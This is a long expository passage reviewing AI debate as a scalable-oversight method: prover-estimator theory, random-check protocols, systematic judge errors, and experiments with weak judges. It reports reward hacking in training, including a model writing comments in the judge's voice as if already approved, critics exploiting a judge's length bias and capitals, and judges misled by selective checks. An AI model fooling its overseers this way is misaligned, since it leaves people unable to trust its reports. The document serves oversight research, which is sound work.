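Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies support a drug's efficacy. Suppose there are 99 studies and 66 support it. To deny that a majority do, the estimator has to treat at least 17 of the 66 as flawed. Even if it divides those 17 flaws evenly across the 66 studies, it must give each one a 26 percent chance of being flawed. The honest prover can pick any of the 66 and gain 0.26 when the judge finds it sound.

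The table gives the honest prover's average score when the claim is true, there is one round of splitting, and $\rho$ is 4.

| What the estimator does | 66 of 99 studies, majority needed | 100 parts, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Denies the claim, then tells the truth about the parts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim and spreads doubt over the parts | 0.26 | 0.01 |

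The estimator's goal is to make the prover's score as low as possible. Its best strategy is to tell the truth in the example with the studies, but to deny a true claim in the example with the 100 parts. Setting $\rho$ to 100 would make honesty the best strategy again, but the honest prover would then score only 0.0001 per debate, which is a very weak training signal.

The property that separates the two arguments is stability. Let $z$ be the true answers to the parts, $z'$ a random set of answers that may contain errors, and $M$ the rule for combining them. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every way of making the errors,

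$$P\big(M(z') \ne M(z)\big) \le \rho \cdot \max_i P\big(z'_i \ne z_i\big).$$

In other words, if no part has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho$ percent chance of being wrong. The argument from the studies is stable with $\rho = 4$. The argument that needs all 100 parts has a $\rho$ of 100, because if one randomly chosen part is false, each part has only a 1 percent chance of being the false one, but the conclusion is always wrong.

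An earlier version of this definition limited conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a part is true given the answers to others. This caused an error in the paper's main theorem, and the corrected version limits each part's overall probability instead.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem has one half for each side. If the prover knows the answer to every part that could come up, and its argument is stable at every split, it can earn at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average against any estimator, however powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow these conditions to fail on a small share of questions. On the other side, for any prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that keeps the prover's average score to at most

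$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computing. A prover that lies on a tenth of the questions can therefore earn at most nine-tenths of the honest score, plus $\eta$. This half of the theorem doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument may cost an honest prover the debate but doesn't give a dishonest one a way to win on average.

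This restriction is serious for software because one bad line can make a whole program fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could support its code with many tests, so that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. That can make the argument stable, but a fault that appears in only one rare payment could still go undetected. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring formal proofs that a computer can check, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

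The guarantee also holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the right estimator can lose on W as long as it does well enough over many programs. That may be acceptable in training, but it is awkward for an engineer who needs a verdict on one program.

The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training can find one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover can tell them from the truth. Each correction requires access to the truth, so nobody can run this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. The limit on the estimator's size also grows like $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. For the 99 studies, that factor is about $10^{89}$. The theorem is therefore practical only if the prover splits each claim into a handful of parts, and even then training has to find the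 estimator by some other means.

### Replacing the estimator with a random check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The proponent splits the claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. If the challenger can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues on that part. After the last split, the judge checks a single answer.

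The odds come from giving each part a weight. The weights must add up to at least 1 within every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion, and the challenger finds the weights that do this with the smallest total. For the 66 supporting studies, reversing any 17 is enough to change the majority, so each study gets a weight of $1/17$ and the total is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the claim, reversing any one of them would be enough, so each would need a weight of 1, for a total of 50. The smallest total is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest $\rho$ for which an argument is stable.

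Suppose the proponent's conclusion is false. Correcting all its wrong answers would change the conclusion, so the wrong answers together have a weight of at least 1. If the total weight is at most $\rho$, the challenger picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning applies at the next split, because the proponent is now defending another false claim. After $d$ splits, the judge finds the proponent's answer wrong with probability at least

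$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds of splitting, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Running the debate 191 times, and accepting the claim only if the proponent wins every time, raises that chance to 95 percent. If each claim has 99 parts, the full argument has about 970,000 parts at the bottom level, so running the debates takes far less checking than going through every part. If every part had to be true, $\rho$ would be 99, and reaching the same 95 percent would take about 2.9 million runs.

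| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the parts | The estimator, with probabilities | The proponent, with definite answers |
| Who chooses the next part | The prover | The challenger, at random |
| What happens to an unstable argument | An honest prover may score too little | The proponent loses at once |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over questions | On every question |
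| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |

The guarantee is worst-case because the only randomness is in the challenger's choice. The 1 in 64 chance applies to W itself, even if W is an unusual program that its developers designed to fool this challenger. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's probabilities only have to look right to the prover on average, so they may be badly wrong for W.

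The type of equilibrium affects how easily debaters can be trained. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply, so the estimator may need a new reply every time the prover finds a new way to argue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Li and colleagues' protocol instead uses dominant strategies, which work whatever the other side does. The challenger can use the same rule for choosing parts against every proponent, and a proponent with a true claim and a stable argument can always win by giving correct answers. Li and colleagues expect training to reach this equilibrium more easily, which is plausible because neither side has to keep up with the other, but no debaters were trained in either paper.

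Several difficulties remain:

- An honest proponent still has to find a stable argument and know the answer to every part.
- Everyone has to agree on the rule for combining the parts.
- The judge must never make a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected a true answer 1 percent of the time, an honest proponent would win all 191 runs only about 15 percent of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority would solve this if the errors were independent, but not if they were systematic.

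The number of questions can't fall much either. Li and colleagues prove that if debaters can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, checking such an argument takes a number of questions proportional to $\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$, three splits and at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, it takes at least 58 questions. This includes questions that an honest challenger answers itself by predicting the judge's answers. Because the bound applies to each argument separately, they call their protocol "instance-optimal". The bound also supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would be likely to find any flaw in it.

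### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

An honest challenger can lead the judge to the library function that W relies on for rounding and still lose, because the judge trusts the outdated documentation. The protocols above all reduce a large dispute to a small question and depend on the judge to answer it correctly.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK government's AI Security Institute, 2025), Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, suggested a remedy. He assumes that people answer at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, but that we don't know which ones. The challenger may then choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers it likes. With unlimited debaters, the proponent can win exactly when it has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

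For W, the challenger could override any answer the judge gives about the documentation. The proponent would need further evidence, such as a test payment containing a fraction of a cent, and the argument would have to hold up even if the challenger overrode a different small set of answers.

The share of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people misjudge 1 percent of the questions they normally get about code, and all of these concern library versions. Trained debaters might steer every dispute towards library versions, where the judge would be wrong every time. Measuring the error on the questions that trained debaters ask would avoid this, but someone would have to establish that people answer those questions well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do alignment research, optimisation pressure removes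 the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

In a comment on UK AISI's post, Wei Dai raised the opposite problem. The questions relevant to W may make up far less than 1 percent of the questions people are asked. The challenger could then override every relevant answer, and no proponent could defend W, however good it was. Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers to compare against. He also suggested that developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, though he acknowledged that this would base $\varepsilon$ on what is workable instead of what is safe.

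The challenger's set of questions may also be too large to write down. Irving proposed freezing a copy of the challenger at the start and asking it, for each question, whether to override the judge. Resetting the copy each time keeps its answers consistent, and sampling ordinary questions shows whether it overrides the judge too often. But the copy would have to work out its whole plan in advance, which could be very hard. Irving's result is about optimal play, and he was unsure how much would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

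Shared mistakes are also a problem for arguments that look stable. If all 66 studies used the same faulty test, and the judge doesn't recognise the fault, every random check will favour the proponent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about the paper of the same name, says debate may not work partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Facts the judge has not learned

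A judge may also be unbiased but missing a fact. That does little harm if the fact is easy to check once someone mentions it, such as which library version the servers run.

Knowledge that comes from experience is harder to convey. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could follow step by step. Barnes and Christiano think that such cases are common, and that debate is poorly suited to knowledge an AI system has learned from patterns in data. The side with the right answer can then lose because it has no argument the judge can check. Sometimes, though, human judges know things the models don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work on oversight and found that this advantage had probably contributed to the good results. It will shrink as models improve.

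In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner and colleagues argue that AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts about the world than by carrying out enormous computations. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. This task looks intractable in general, and AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned which cases occur in nature. But in the paper's mathematical model, the debaters don't know what the judge will accept and have to learn it from the verdicts. The model doesn't cover the reverse case, in which the judge lacks facts that the debaters have learned. Unlike the results on optimal play, it deals with learning directly, though with idealised learners instead of language models.

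Lechner and colleagues first show that winning debates doesn't necessarily teach the debaters the right answers. In their example, the debaters repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question, and the proponent has two possible arguments. The sound one convinces the judge of the right answer whatever the challenger replies. If the proponent uses the other, the judge accepts the challenger's reply. The proponent starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after losing.

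Suppose the challenger tries to minimise its defeats in the worst case. In the worst case, the proponent always uses the sound argument, so the challenger loses every round whatever it says. Every strategy is therefore equally good by this measure, including always agreeing with the proponent. If the challenger always agrees, a proponent that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens with probability 1/4, is never corrected. On average, the proponent is then wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds but loses at most 1.5 debates in total. If the challenger counts only the defeats it could have avoided, it has a reason to object every time, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5 over the whole run.

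That correction isn't always enough. In another example, every verdict on a particular question reveals the right answer, but two debaters who each minimise their avoidable defeats can still be wrong half the time. A strong opponent could beat the proponent half the time on other questions anyway, so the proponent's worst case is no worse if it ignores the verdicts. Cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake, and Lechner and colleagues suggest training cooperative debaters might be promising. But the example is artificial, and it shows a weakness in a worst-case objective more than in competition, since a sensible proponent would notice what the verdicts reveal.

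For cooperative debaters, the debate learning dimension, $d$, is the largest number of mistakes that any sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best deterministic learner. The debaters see only the verdicts, not the right answers, so they have to track how many mistakes they would have made under every judge that is still possible.

Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. In one construction there are $4d$ arguments, and the debaters must find out whether any of them proves that the answer is "yes". They can try two per debate. If the judge wrongly rejects the winning argument $k$ times, trying each argument once isn't enough, and the expected number of mistakes can reach about $kd$. With $d = 10$, 20 wrong verdicts can cause about 200 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, the number of mistakes is roughly $k$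 plus terms that grow more slowly. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that limits the damage to at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. But the wrong verdicts in the construction fall where they do the most harm, and in that case a judge who is wrong in 1 percent of debates could train a system that is wrong far more often.

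## How well do weaker judges choose in experiments?

Experiments measure how often real judges reach the right verdict, which results about optimal play and idealised learners don't show. Researchers take questions with known answers, have people or AI systems argue about them before a judge who is weaker or knows less, and count the correct verdicts. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

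### The first experiments

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When two AI debaters argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

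In later experiments, debaters argued in words. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, describes a typical set-up. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can support their claims with certified quotations. In 2022, debates between people that lasted only one or two turns did not help judges answer reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let people debate at greater length, and their judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in consultancy.

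Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate before weaker models and human judges. The weaker models chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help, and the humans 88 percent, compared with 60 percent. A study led by Zachary Kenton (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

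### Why these tests favour debate

When the judge can't read the source text, debate has an advantage that has little to do with argument. Suppose the engineer can't open the payment software and sees only the lines that the AI systems quote. Two opposing systems will quote different lines, so the engineer sees more of the program. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that part of the gain with hidden text came from finding evidence, and that an overseer who can see everything but can't follow it needs a different kind of help.

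The choice of baseline also matters. In most early experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 95 percent of the time when it is right and 45 percent when it is wrong. If half the answers are wrong, the judge reaches the right verdict in 75 percent of cases. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90 percent of the time, that rises to 91 percent. Debate with a judge accuracy of 85 percent would be more accurate than consultancy in the first case and less accurate in the second.

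When the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, the result depends on how honest the model already is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider the extreme case of a judge who believes whatever the AI system says. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, so this judge would be right just as often while providing no oversight.

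### Measuring how far a protocol favours the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure what an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. They run the same question twice, once with the system arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer in the first run, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference is

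$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the score is zero, which is right for no oversight. A judge who ignores the system and gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 scores $\log 0.7 - \log 0.3$, or about 0.85, so listening to a persuasive system can be worse than ignoring it.

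Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the judge, overseeing five stronger systems, some of which had a calculator. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Reading a single argument was no better than judging alone, and consultancy, where the judge could also question the consultant, was worse. The researchers suspect that questioning gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. Lengthening the debates made no significant difference.

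The experiment used a formula that works out to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$ instead of the logarithms, because a probability of zero would make the original measure infinite. Both versions require a model that follows instructions to argue for the wrong answer. A model with its own reasons to deceive might argue for it better.

Oversight also fails more often as the gap in strength between the judge and the debaters grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measures this gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect about 91 percent of the points. The paper studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which can then oversee a still stronger one. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the last system, oversight by debate succeeded about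 52 percent of the time, and it succeeded less often when the last system was stronger.

### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues removed both of the advantages described above by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, and by not requiring any model to defend a position it disagrees with. One model, the proposer, answers the question and defends its answer. In debate, a second copy of the model acts as critic and can agree or disagree with the answer. Consultancy, the baseline, has no critic. In both setups, the judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

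The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate |
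|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |

The gains are measured in macro-F1 rather than accuracy. F1 combines the share of answers labeled "correct" that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge labels "correct". Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "incorrect". If 75 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 75 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 43 percent because it never identifies a wrong answer. This matters because a consultant's arguments tend to make judges accept everything.

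The three large gains are statistically significant ($p < 0.001$ for code and $p < 0.01$ for the puzzles), and the two small changes are not ($p = 0.93$ and $0.23$). When the judge was given simpler instructions, consultancy did better and the gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.3, which is still significant ($p < 0.001$). Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions.

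Where debate helped, the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. For an engineer deciding whether to release payment software, accepting a faulty version is a more expensive mistake than rejecting a sound one.

#### An objection the judge can check

*When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the experiments, gives an example of how the critic helped. One programming problem asked for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The proposer's program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong, and accepted the program.

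The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$, when every non-root node is a child of the root. A tree with three nodes therefore has a sum of at least 5, but the program would accept a request for a sum of 3. The judge could have checked this without the critic but had not. After the critique, it worked out the bound itself, traced that input, and rejected the program.

In all five pairings, the debater model was better at recognising correct answers than at solving the problems itself, but debate helped in only three, so this advantage isn't enough on its own. The gains tracked how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the judge saw only the problem and the answer. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was less than one point better.

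The critic has to notice errors that the judge would miss when reading the answer alone and turn them into claims that the judge can test, and the judge then has to test them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who reached correct verdicts had done their own checking. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67 percent of consultancies and 53 percent of debates. In the pairings where debate helped, judges had done their own checking in 91 to 100 percent of debates.

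In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when $n$ was zero. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly credited the program with a special case for zero, and it accepted the program with high confidence.

There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is hard to say which condition matters more. Those two pairings also involved some of the less capable models, so general ability could explain the pattern. It is still sensible to follow the practical advice to test whether the critic outperforms the judge on a small set of questions with known answers, and then read some transcripts.

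Argument after the critic's first speech didn't help. Removing it left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. On the code problems, consultancy still did worse than debate when a second independent consultant was added. If similar results held for the payment software, the engineer could ask for one independent criticism of W and skip the rest of the debate.

### When a few checks make things worse

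A judge who checks claims can still choose the wrong answer by checking the wrong claims. In 2026, one researcher tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds, each a continent with several states. For each question, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a description of the world and argued for opposite answers. The judge had no description but could ask another model whether particular statements in the debate were true. The table shows how often the wrong side won.

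| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, three per question. The increase for the larger judge is too big to be chance. The smaller judge's increases are less certain, and those for one and five checks could easily be noise. With 20 checks the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates. The experiment had no consultancy baseline, so it shows how limited checking affects debate, but not whether debate beats a single adviser.

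The larger judge's new errors came mostly from misleading answers. It once asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the answer was "no", which weakened an honest argument. A better source of answers might fix this. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the wrong side had said, and then trusted that side. In the same way, an engineer might feel reassured about W after confirming that its documentation says it rounds to the nearest cent, even though the documentation is out of date.

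### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters in most of these experiments have to keep defending their answer even after a good objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them switch answers. Two models each answer a question. They then look for the claim that their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the transcript after they agree, or after five turns if they don't.

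Jiang and colleagues drew on three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They tested two pairs of models. One pair was OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept only the 620 cases where exactly one model in the pair was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Google's small Gemma-3-4B.

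| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading both models' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| By always following the better of the two models | 64.6% |

Judges using debate did no better here than chance, which is 50 percent with two answers. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in eight of them.

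The advantage depended heavily on the models. It was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 but 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. The second pair scored 56.5 percent, compared with 59.3 percent when the judge just read their separate arguments. The advantage also depended on the judge. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges by ability, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for the two stronger ones.

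The judge contributed very little to these results. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and when they did, the GPT-4o mini judge adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. It behaved much like the credulous judge in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example, who does well only because the models are mostly truthful. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and acknowledge that two models can agree on a wrong answer. Their method looks useful for getting better answers from honest models, but it gives an engineer little protection if both systems have the same reason to approve W.

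### Training debaters to win

None of the models in the 2026 experiments described so far had been trained to debate. If developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards, the models will learn to argue in whatever way wins. This is meant to improve their answers, but it may only make them better at fooling the judge.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an early attempt to train debaters by self-play, in which copies of one model compete against each other. The training didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later reported the first success, on questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. However, most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read arguments from two separate consultants, one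 for each answer. Much of that advantage therefore seems to have come from the judge hearing both sides, rather than from the sides replying to each other.

In both projects, researchers told debaters which of two given answers to defend and measured whether the judge picked the right one. A company training a model to write payment software cares more about whether training improves the software. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of improvement in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition mathematics, where they could check the answers.

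#### The set-up

The model being trained was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. This baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but replaces the human annotators with an AI model.

In debate, the same model also plays a critic that reads the solution and replies to it. The judge then votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic loses reward for exceeding a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Neither method trains on the known answers, but Kenton and colleagues also trained a model directly on them to see what was achievable.

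| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The absolute gain was only about two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

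#### After the peak

After peaking, the baseline's accuracy declined as training continued, even though its reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues plot this decline without stating its size. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Developers without an answer key couldn't tell when the baseline's accuracy had peaked, so they would probably train it for too long.

This decline is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task well. The baseline model learned to write comments in the judge's or the critic's voice, as if someone had already approved the solution. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

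To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about zero.

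Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones scores 0.63. If the model learns to fool the judge into accepting 68 correct and 25 incorrect answers, the score drops to 0.25, although the judge is still right 73 percent of the time. In the experiment, the score fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

Reward hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the reward came from the judge, models earned almost as much on new problems as on training problems. The gap was much larger when the reward came from the known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics changes. If so, training on fairly few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a trick that works almost everywhere.

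#### When the critic fools the judge

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. In a post on the Google DeepMind team's blog, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (also the paper's title), Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with the limit, critics used capital letters and claimed that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error.

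Kenton and colleagues cite similar work by Wells and co-authors (2026), in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections but the solutions still became more accurate. This can happen because even an unfair critic may find a good solution harder to defeat. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept some dishonesty from the critic, since developers would use only the solution. That is reasonable for training a model to write software, but it wouldn't help an engineer who has to rely on the verdict about W, because the verdict is less informative if the critic can make the judge reject sound versions.

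A further test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic. A critic that can recognise an error still has to find a way to convince the particular judge it faces.

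#### Other variations

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Letting the writer reply to the critic made this judge more reliable, nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with a single critique. An extra reply made no difference for the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found no benefit from later speeches, but they didn't train their models, and their successful judges could check the critic's first objection.

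In another test, the writer was instructed to give a wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts soon overrode this instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Once trained, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. This is mildly encouraging, but an instruction is easier to train away than a habit or goal the model has already learned.

Pairwise comparison did badly in a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. They had expected a correct solution to make the flaws in an incorrect one more obvious. The experiment had no separate set of new problems.

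Guan and Du had found that comparison helped to select correct solutions in tournaments without debate. The two results are compatible, because Guan and Du didn't train a model to win their comparisons. A judge that compares ordinary solutions well can still do badly when the solutions come from a model trained to win that judge's comparisons.

The prover-estimator game, the theoretical remedy for obfuscated arguments, has also had a first test with trained models. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play the game on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still report that the incentives were misaligned.

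### Choosing among many outputs

In most of these experiments, the judge decides whether one answer is correct or which of two is right. But an engineer with fifty versions of the payment software wants to know whether the winning version is any good. The research group Arcadia Alignment came closest to testing this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with each critique and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. A solution does well if this probability stays high when the critic chooses the most damaging critique, much as W's margin depends on its strongest rival.

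Arcadia Alignment used best-of-$n$ selection, which means drawing $n$ solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If there are $N$ solutions in all and they are ranked from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the probability of choosing the solution with rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 10 draws from 50 solutions, the judge picks one of the top five about 65 percent of the time. Raising the number of draws, $n$, puts more pressure on the judge, much as longer training does, because the solutions the judge rates highest are chosen more often.

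On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered the share of correct solutions. Showing the judge a critique reversed that drop, and letting the writer reply helped further. On colour-grid puzzles, even the judge's score alone improved selection by about 20 points. On mathematical proofs that a computer could check, a critique helped but a reply to it hurt, and giving the writer more time to think worked better than debate.

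In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made no detectable difference, but the experiment used only 28 problems and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. The result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate against a critic that didn't learn was no better than the baseline. This may be because thousands of training steps expose weaknesses that choosing among 50 solutions does not. Writing the solutions, critiques and replies cost around $500 per problem, which limits how far anyone can extend the method.

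Even in this experiment, the judge scored each solution separately. Nobody compared the chosen solution directly with the other 49, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was a Condorcet winner. The experiment also measured success with an answer key. None of the 2026 experiments used human judges, and none tested selection among many open-ended outputs without an answer key, as when an engineer chooses between long programs that differ in safety, clarity and ease of maintenance.

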